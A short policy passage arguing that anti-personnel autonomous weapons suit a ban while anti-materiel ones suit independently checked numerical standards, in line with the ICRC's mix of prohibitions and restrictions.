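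A ban is convincing for some autonomous weapons and standards for others. A ban makes most sense for weapons that target people, because tests would have to cover surrender, injury and disguise as well as recognition. It is also easier to justify because armies can fight without such weapons. Standards suit weapons that attack missiles, ships or radars, because these targets are fewer and more distinctive and having no defence can have serious consequences. The ICRC's combination of prohibitions and restrictions roughly follows this division. The standards would still need numerical requirements and someone other than the weapon's owner to check them. The experts have until late 2028 to agree on both.
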